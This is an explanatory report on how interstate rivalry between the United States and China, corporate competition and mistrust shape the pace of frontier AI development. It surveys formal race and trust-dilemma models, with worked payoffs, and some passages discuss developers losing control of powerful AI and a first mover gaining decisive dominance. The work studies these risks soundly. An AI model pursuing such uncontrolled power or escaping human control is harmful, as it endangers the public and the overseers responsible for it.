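# How interstate rivalry and mistrust shape the pace of frontier AI development

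## Who develops frontier AI, and what rivalry and mistrust mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build almost all of these models, and nearly all of the leading companies are based in the United States or China. The companies compete for business, while the two governments each worry about falling behind the other. Either pressure could make developers go faster than they would like, or leave them less time to make sure they can control what they build. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each pressure affects the pace of development.

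### The developers and their money

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI), Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia also build models.

China has dozens of AI developers. Some focus almost entirely on AI, such as DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Others are large technology companies that can draw on older businesses: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The food-delivery company Meituan also released a competitive model in June 2026. Many Chinese developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, whereas the leading American companies mostly do not publish theirs.

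Much of the American money comes from private investors and other technology companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) described how Amazon and Google, besides being shareholders, rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it.

Chinese developers have far less to spend than American ones. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, cites an estimate that China's AI start-ups raised barely a tenth as much venture capital as their American counterparts between 2023 and 2026. Some of the capital comes from state guidance funds, through which Chinese authorities steer investment towards favoured industries, and state banks have instructions to prioritise technology lending. The big platforms fund their own AI work. According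 to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Tencent and Alibaba together put about 120 billion yuan (roughly $18 billion) into AI in a single quarter. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Leading AI companies*, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them.

### What governments control

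Both governments leave the building of frontier models to companies, but they control several things that the companies need.

Access to chips is probably the most important factor in the gap between American and Chinese developers. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it would benefit if its Chinese competitors were short of chips, but the ownership figures also support it. The controls have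 limits, however. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) entirely on Chinese-made processors.

Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and governments have a say over power plants, grids and building permits. The bank JPMorganChase lists vast energy infrastructure among China's advantages, along with control over critical points in the hardware supply chain.

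Governments can control developers more directly through law. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Chinese policy puts much of its emphasis on using AI. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes a State Council programme, AI+, for bringing AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration.

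Frontier AI companies also do military and intelligence work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The awards are small for these companies, but they make the state a customer and give foreign governments a reason to see the companies as part of American power.

### Two layers of competition

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while states compete for security and power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made roughly this distinction, treating a military AI race among states separately from a corporate one. The distinction matters because the two kinds of competition can differ in at least five ways, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

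- What losing costs. A company that falls behind loses customers and staff, and in the worst case it goes under or a competitor buys it. A state may fear for its survival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others. Patell and Guest add that governments facing such a threat might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Neither paper takes this kind of dominance for granted. But a government that believes in it has a reason to hurry whether or not it is possible.
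- How many competitors there are. JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Among companies the count is higher and depends on where one stops: three at the American frontier by Gul's reckoning, five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and dozens more in China. Two governments should find it easier to strike a bargain than twenty companies would, although each government would then have to hold its own companies to it.
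- How large the leads are. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lead of one American company over the next can be much shorter. So a company might lose its place by pausing for a few weeks, in a country that could afford to wait longer.
- What each knows of the others. American companies can hire one another's staff and buy one another's products. Western observers of Chinese companies rely mostly on technical papers and news reports, as Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* explains; its own contribution was to comb through job advertisements. Open-weight models help, but only once they are out. Rendall and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody can count AI capability as one counts planes or missiles, so two governments may come to quite different views of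 who is ahead.
- Whether a higher authority can enforce a bargain. Two American companies can sign a contract and go to court over it, and Congress can bind them both by law. No court stands above the United States and China. Anthropic's chief executive builds his plan for slowing AI around the same divide: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separates coordination among companies in democratic countries from coordination with authoritarian governments. For the companies, he writes, some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. Between states the trouble is checking compliance. An authority that can enforce a bargain can also forbid one.

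Competition between companies and rivalry between states affect each other. American companies cite China when they argue about rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives an early case from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. States also see company products as signs of a rival's power. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the feat to American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest quote. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought that competitive pressures might worsen geopolitical tensions "or vice versa". It is hard to say much more without looking at particular decisions.

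### Race, rivalry and mistrust

In a race, each developer or state moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears that another will get there first. Speed alone doesn't prove a race, because a company might build at the same pace without competitors. Showing that a race exists requires some evidence of how fast developers or states would have moved without competitors, which nobody can observe directly.

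Interstate rivalry is a lasting relation in which two states treat each other as competitors for security and power and expect conflict. Most people would agree that the United States and China are rivals in this sense. Rivals do not have to race, however, and whether these two are in a race over frontier AI is much more contested. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls them "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the opposite view, that the story of a US-China race began as a fiction and the race that does exist is mainly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues are closer to this view, since they find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than people.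 Liu and Widder are also sceptical in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), and compare the alarm over DeepSeek's model in early 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

Mistrust is the belief that the other side is unlikely to keep to restraint if one's own side does. It differs from hostility, which is an attitude rather than a belief about conduct. A state can mistrust a rival without suspecting it of lying. Patell and Guest observe that the people who run a country change, and that their aims can change with their power, so even a sincere promise may be weak evidence of what the same government will do ten years later.

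Rivalry and mistrust can exist without each other, and either can keep states from slowing AI development. Suppose states A and B would both prefer to go slowly if the other did too, but neither can see into the other's laboratories, and each thinks there is about an even chance that the other would secretly carry on. Both may well carry on, even though neither wants to win anything. Now suppose states C and D would trust each other's word on any subject, but each wants to be first for the power it would bring, so neither offers to slow down. Inspectors could help A and B a great deal, but they could not help C and D, who have made no promise to inspect.

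Real competitors usually have some of both, and their own descriptions do not always make clear which matters more. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reports that the American companies seem to see slowing down as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because none wants to go first without assurance that the others will not take advantage. If assurance is all they lack, they are in the position of A and B. But Martin also mentions the stock market's likely reaction, which would give a company a reason not to slow down even if it trusted its competitors completely.

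Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Under Amodei's plan, for example, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

Safety work covers the research, testing, safeguards and delays meant to keep AI systems under control and prevent their misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists several examples, including careful training, safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, methods for looking inside a model, and a developer's willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back takes little research money, but it takes time, and in a race a delay can benefit rivals.

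### Three effects that people run together

"Racing makes AI more dangerous" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Competition may bring stronger models sooner by drawing in more money, chips and people. When the competitors are states, it is uncertain whether competition speeds progress up or slows it down. Fear of China may lead Washington to spend more, but it also led to the chip controls, which are meant to hold Chinese developers back.

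Competition may also reduce safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual mechanism. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others follow to keep up, and all of them do less safety work than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. This can happen even if capabilities improve no faster, because a company can release the same model a month earlier by skipping a month of tests.

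Finally, competition may make developers and governments less willing to slow down in the future, when they have better reason to. A government could fund safety research generously now and still refuse to give up its lead later. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

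### Kinds of evidence

No single method can show how much of any of these effects comes from states. Formal models show what follows from given assumptions about aims and information, but other methods are needed to test whether Washington and Beijing fit those assumptions. Past technology races and arms agreements involved real governments with a great deal at stake, but there are few of them, and states often ran those programmes themselves, whereas companies build frontier AI. The recent record of companies and governments is the most direct evidence, but companies and states have been competing at the same time, so the effects of each rivalry are hard to separate. People who want fewer rules for their own reasons also have a strong incentive to cite competition with China.

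The 2026 proposals to slow AI development show what company leaders and officials say they would accept, mostly before anyone has had to give anything up. Technical studies of verification can establish what inspectors would be able to detect, but not whether a government would let them in. In surveys and simulation exercises, researchers can ask people directly, or change one condition and observe how they respond, but the participants lose nothing by their choices.

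## Formal models of races: how rivalry and the number of competitors affect safety

A formal model of a race is a game with a few exact rules. The modeller specifies what the players want, can do and know about each other, then works out what each would choose. The result can show which features make a race dangerous. This helps in comparing races between states, where the stakes are higher, with races between companies, where the leads are shorter.

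Much of the work on AI races starts from a short report, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

### A race between two teams

In the report's model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change.
- Each team picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
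- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

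Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ. The follower therefore holds back as long as

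(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

If the leader is any safer than Δ/e, the follower gains by undercutting it. If the leader is less safe than that, it takes an unnecessary risk. So the leader settles at Δ/e, or at complete safety if its lead, Δ, is at least e. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

Two hostile states with a lead of Δ = 0.1 and an enmity of e = 1 end up with a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.4, and it would do so because it gets nothing from the leader's success. Two companies with the same lead but an enmity of only 0.2 end up at 0.5. If their lead is only 0.02, however, their safety level is 0.1, the same as the states'. With these enmities, the states are safer than the companies only if their lead is more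 than five times as large. Whether rivalry between states is worse than competition between companies therefore depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. Both are probably larger between states, so the question can't be settled from the model alone.

Δ is a developer's lead divided by the delay that making its AI completely safe would cause. If that delay is ten months, a one-month lead gives a Δ of 0.1. If it is five years, even a seven-month lead gives a Δ of only about 0.12. A large lead in capabilities may therefore leave time for very little of the safety work if that work is slow.

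Since capability is fixed, no competitor in this model responds to a rival by spending more on chips or staff. The model shows how competition reduces safety work, but not whether competition also brings stronger AI sooner by attracting more funding.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for any number of teams and for three levels of knowledge. Each team's capability falls at random somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter a lot and cutting corners gains a team relatively little. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

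| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and with more teams it is less likely to win. But extra teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the teams that know they are weak take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the chance of disaster, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

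Surprisingly, teams with no information are the safest, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it would. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. With two teams and full information, halving enmity (e) lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

In this model, merging a country's companies into one national project can reduce safety, despite leaving fewer competitors, if it turns a commercial contest into a military one. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each picks a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.2 choose complete safety. If they merge into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the safety level drops to 0.5.

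*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of that critical size and lowers it on the other. So a government that subsidises its developers, or cuts off a rival's chips, can't tell from the effect on speed alone whether the policy will raise or lower the risk.

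### When luck helps decide the winner

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the luck involved in real research. Its parameter m measures how decisive a race is, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state with a performance advantage of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). If d is 0.1, the better performer wins about 52% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 10, and almost always when m = 100. As m grows without limit, the model again gives the formula Δ/e.

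More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones only when the race is decisive. In an example with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. A state that knows only its own capability is never safer than one that knows nothing.

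Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a state misled by hype into believing progress is certain will cut corners on safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each controls a smaller share of the total risk. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where a developer in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

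### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that close races can be less dangerous than uneven ones, the reverse of what the formula Δ/e implies. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

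If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can deploy something just as powerful with less risk. The two models differ because the follower in the original game only threatens to deploy its technology, and the leader's precautions decide the outcome. A country that holds a rival back to stay ahead can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the rival gives up or grows desperate.

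Their other main result is that making a powerful system somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, if each deployment of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold it back in the safest equilibrium, at least until neither is ahead. If the risk is below about 17%, they always deploy it. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore leave the world in more danger, while research that cut it to 2% would help. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, because they already deploy whatever they have.

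Enmity itself never helps in this model. Where it has any effect on the chance of disaster, it raises it.

### Races with many rounds

A race may also have many steps, and a developer can be careful or careless at each one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained.

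When the finish is near, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two careful developers share the prize, while two careless ones share it v times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Developers therefore do better if both are careful than if both are careless when 1 > (1 − p)v, or p > 1 − 1/v. Careful behaviour needs a higher p to spread, because a careless developer takes the whole prize when it meets a careful one. With these meetings included, the condition is p > 1 − 1/(3v).

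If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers all end up careless, even though they would all be better off careful. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to keep them careful. Below 33%, they are all better off careless, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm. But welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, and counting harm to the public would raise the level of safety worth enforcing.

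When the finish is far off, the gains from each step outweigh the distant prize, and careful strategies prevail, including starting carefully and then copying the other side's last move. Developers' behavior therefore depends heavily on when they believe the race will end. A government convinced that decisive AI is two years away has a reason to act as if the race is short, even if it is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people play such games much as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk of a private setback was 90%. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and pairs who had both chosen it tended to do so again. This fits the worry about frustrated laggards, although participants, unlike national leaders, don't answer to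 a cabinet, army or electorate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage the risk. This threshold rises at a steady rate. If the risk beyond it is low, both firms race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Faster safety progress favours waiting, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

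In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can see each other's progress, which helps them hold back. The model treats stopping as permanent, so a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and may then stop too. The earlier finding that information is dangerous concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, which can tempt a state to cut corners, whereas knowing that the rival has stopped can make it safe to stop. This suggests that inspections that could confirm a halt without revealing how good each side's models are would be more useful than full openness.

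### States that care about relative power

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes a short model of geopolitical rivalry. In the model, each state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. Alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts it to the minimum. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this result a prisoner's dilemma.

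The conclusion follows, but it depends less on ψ than it seems to. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. Racing then adds 4 to its security whatever the rival does, even if ψ is zero. Rivalry changes only how the two states value the outcome. With ψ = 0.5, each gets 5 if both race and 3 if both hold back, so by their own measure they are better off racing. With ψ = 1.5, each gets −5 if both race and −3 if both hold back. Both would then do better by holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma on these payoffs alone. For lower values of ψ, the dilemma depends on the harm from unsafe AI, which the states' payoffs leave out.

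The model assumes that governments give no weight to a disaster, so it can't be evidence that they actually give it none. It does account for a possibility that enmity can miss, that a state may lose from each step of a rival's progress even if no one wins the race.

Rivalry may explain only part of developers' haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: developers value early gains over later ones (discounting), each ignores part of the risk it puts on others (the shared hazard), and they compete for the prize (the contest). The distinction matters because a treaty that removed the contest would not make developers less impatient.

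### Does the winner take all?

The original game has one winner and one prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. Coming second would not be catastrophic if the runner-up could copy the winner's system a few months later.

The model can account for much of this objection. The loser keeps 1 − e, so a race in which second place is nearly as good as first is a race with low enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about weapons, arguing that states have little reason to take great risks over a new fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing would do them little harm. However, the formula uses what governments believe they would lose, whether or not they are right.

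Competitors could also agree to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the original model with a pledge by competitors to give away part of their profits if they win. If the winner gives half to causes that every competitor values as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves. For the hostile pair with a lead of 0.1, the safety level would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. In many cases firms gain by joining the pledge, especially when the race is dangerous.

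An agreement to share the gains works better for companies than for states. Companies can easily divide profits, and a court can enforce their contract unless the winner has become too powerful to sue. States would have to share military superiority, which is hard to divide, and the winner would have to give up part of it when it no longer needed anyone's consent.

### Does safety always cost speed?

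Developers have to trade safety against competitive advantage only if safety is costly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supplier of AI and the firms that build on it. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the supplier's investment in safety. Drug companies also compete fiercely, yet testing has not collapsed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes this to regulators, legal liability, insurance, and doctors and patients who prefer proven drugs.

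Competition can speed up or slow down deployment. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may deploy too early when moving first brings a large advantage, or wait too long in the hope of learning from a rival's experiments.

However, customers pay only for the safety they can notice and benefit from. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this gap as a market failure. The assumption that safety slows development therefore holds best for precautions against shared disasters, which are the focus of the race models. It probably holds even better between states. An army wants weapons that work, but no regulator can make two governments wait to field a system until both have tested it.

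### Is enmity fixed?

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity, e, as given, although they suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. The name is a little misleading, because e compares the loss from a rival's victory with the loss from a disaster, and so can change without any change in how two states feel about each other. Suppose a state values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the model's scale, which runs from disaster at 0 to success at 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is 0.1. A lead of 0.1 is then enough for the leader to choose complete safety. Two governments that loathe each other but fear uncontrolled AI much more have low enmity in this sense.

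Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this idea to two states deciding whether to race or to pause the development of superintelligence. Two of the authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states race when they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, but both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. In some cases the leader pauses and the laggard races, as in the earlier example of the frustrated laggard. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive.

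*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that if the first mover gains enough, players race however large the catastrophe would be. The answer depends on whether a state's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, the disaster may happen whether or not the state races, so its size doesn't affect the decision. But the size matters a great deal if one side's restraint makes the other more careful. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions of this kind, in which both states would rather pause together but race if they doubt each other.

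## Formal models of mistrust: when states that prefer restraint still race

The race models in the previous section deal mainly with rivalry. Models of mistrust start from a state's uncertainty about what its rival will do if the state holds back. International relations scholars built most of these models to explain arms races and wars, long before anyone applied them to AI.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

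In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) pointed out that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, so they respond in kind. This is the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid Japan's coast. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted them to be insecure. He may well have been sincere, but Japan still had to worry about what British ships could do.

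*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that Anthropic's chief executive has urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He presents this as a way to protect democracy, but it gives China and Russia a reason to develop AI faster.

According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis's "spiral model" shows how states that seek only security can fuel competition and sour their relations. Each government knows its own weapons are for defence and assumes the other government knows this too. When the other side objects or arms itself, the first government takes this as a sign of aggressive plans and arms itself further. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that logic, any Soviet complaint about the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning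 aggression.

Governments can also mistake an aggressor for a state that is merely insecure. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War.

It is unclear how many real conflicts are spirals of this kind. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model in which states meet only once that such spirals are probably a small share. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that this need not hold when states meet repeatedly. If one state mistakes a harmless act for a hostile one and retaliates, the retaliation looks like unprovoked aggression to a state that doesn't know about the mistake. In the paper's model, conflict between two peaceful states can remain fairly likely even when such errors become very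 rare.

### Two games, and the facts that decide between them

Mistrust is the real obstacle to restraint only if each state would hold back once it was sure the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even then. Each cell below gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

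If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races either way, and so does B, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had held back.

A trust dilemma swaps the two highest payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When each of two states prefers to hold back if the other does, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects the other to race is better off racing too.

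Which table applies depends largely on whether the winner would gain decisive military power and how likely developers are to lose control of what they build. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4. If racing alone is worth 5 when the state keeps control of its AI and nothing when it doesn't, a 40% risk of losing control brings the average value of racing alone to 3, as in the table. If the risk is below 20%, racing alone is worth more than 4 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A bigger prize raises that threshold. If success is worth 10, the risk has to exceed 60% before a state would rather hold back alongside a restrained rival.

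Katzke and Futerman argue that the two facts are connected. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump also leaves little time to work out how to control the system. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first, so the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't grasp what was coming, the project stayed secret, or rivals still expected to win. Whoever controlled the system might also dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that anyone who finds the prize worth racing for should also find the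 race too dangerous, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

The argument is strongest against people who already believe that winning the race would bring great power. It is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do, because it doesn't include an estimate of how likely loss of control is, and a government may trust its own engineers to prevent it. The danger to democracy will also matter less to an authoritarian government, or to leaders who expect to hold the new power themselves.

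The two states may also have different preferences. If A is in a trust dilemma but B would race against a restrained rival, the only equilibrium is a mutual race, even though A prefers mutual restraint. Some governments never consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but not the possibility that neither would build, and recommended that Britain build.

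### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. Let q be its estimate of that chance. With the payoffs above, holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is at least as good when

4q ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ 2/3.

A state will therefore race even if it likes mutual restraint best and thinks the other state is 60% likely to show restraint.

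Verification can help by providing evidence that the rival is keeping its word, which raises q. It can also give early warning of cheating, which reduces the harm from misplaced trust because the betrayed state can resume its own programme before it falls too far behind. If early warning lifts the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, the expected payoff from holding back becomes 4q + (1 − q), and the threshold falls to one half.

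In general, the threshold equals b/(a + b), where a is what a state gains by holding back rather than racing if the other holds back (4 − 3 = 1), and b is what it loses by holding back if the other races (2 − 0 = 2). Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (The 2 and the 0 seem to be swapped in their printed table.) These payoffs give a threshold of only one ninth, which is why they think even quite poor verification could be enough. But they chose the 10 to illustrate the danger of a race, and a government less worried about that danger will need more reliable verification.

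One state's confidence that its rival wants restraint isn't enough to prevent a race. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version of the game, some states are "bad types" that always act aggressively, and if either state thinks the other is too likely to be one, both race. Suppose Washington is 90% sure that Beijing wants restraint, but Beijing is only 50% sure of Washington. If each must be at least two-thirds sure of the other to hold back, Beijing will race. If Washington knows how little Beijing trusts it, it will race too, despite its confidence in what Beijing wants. A government may therefore do more good by convincing its rival that it wants restraint than by finding out more about its rival.

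### A rival that will race anyway

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where even a huge catastrophe doesn't deter racing, leaves out mutual restraint. Someone will deploy artificial general intelligence, and the players decide only who goes first and when. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, D the damage to each side from a disaster, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

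- for deploying first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for coming second, −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I. Say the system is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1 and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. Players will deploy for any prize above 1.25, even though deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 26.25. The paper calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

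In terms of the trust dilemma, this is a state whose q is zero. The model fairly describes a government that has decided its rival will never stop, but it doesn't show that such a government is right. The paper contrasts its result with a model by researchers at the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race is under way and restraint can be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of moving first.

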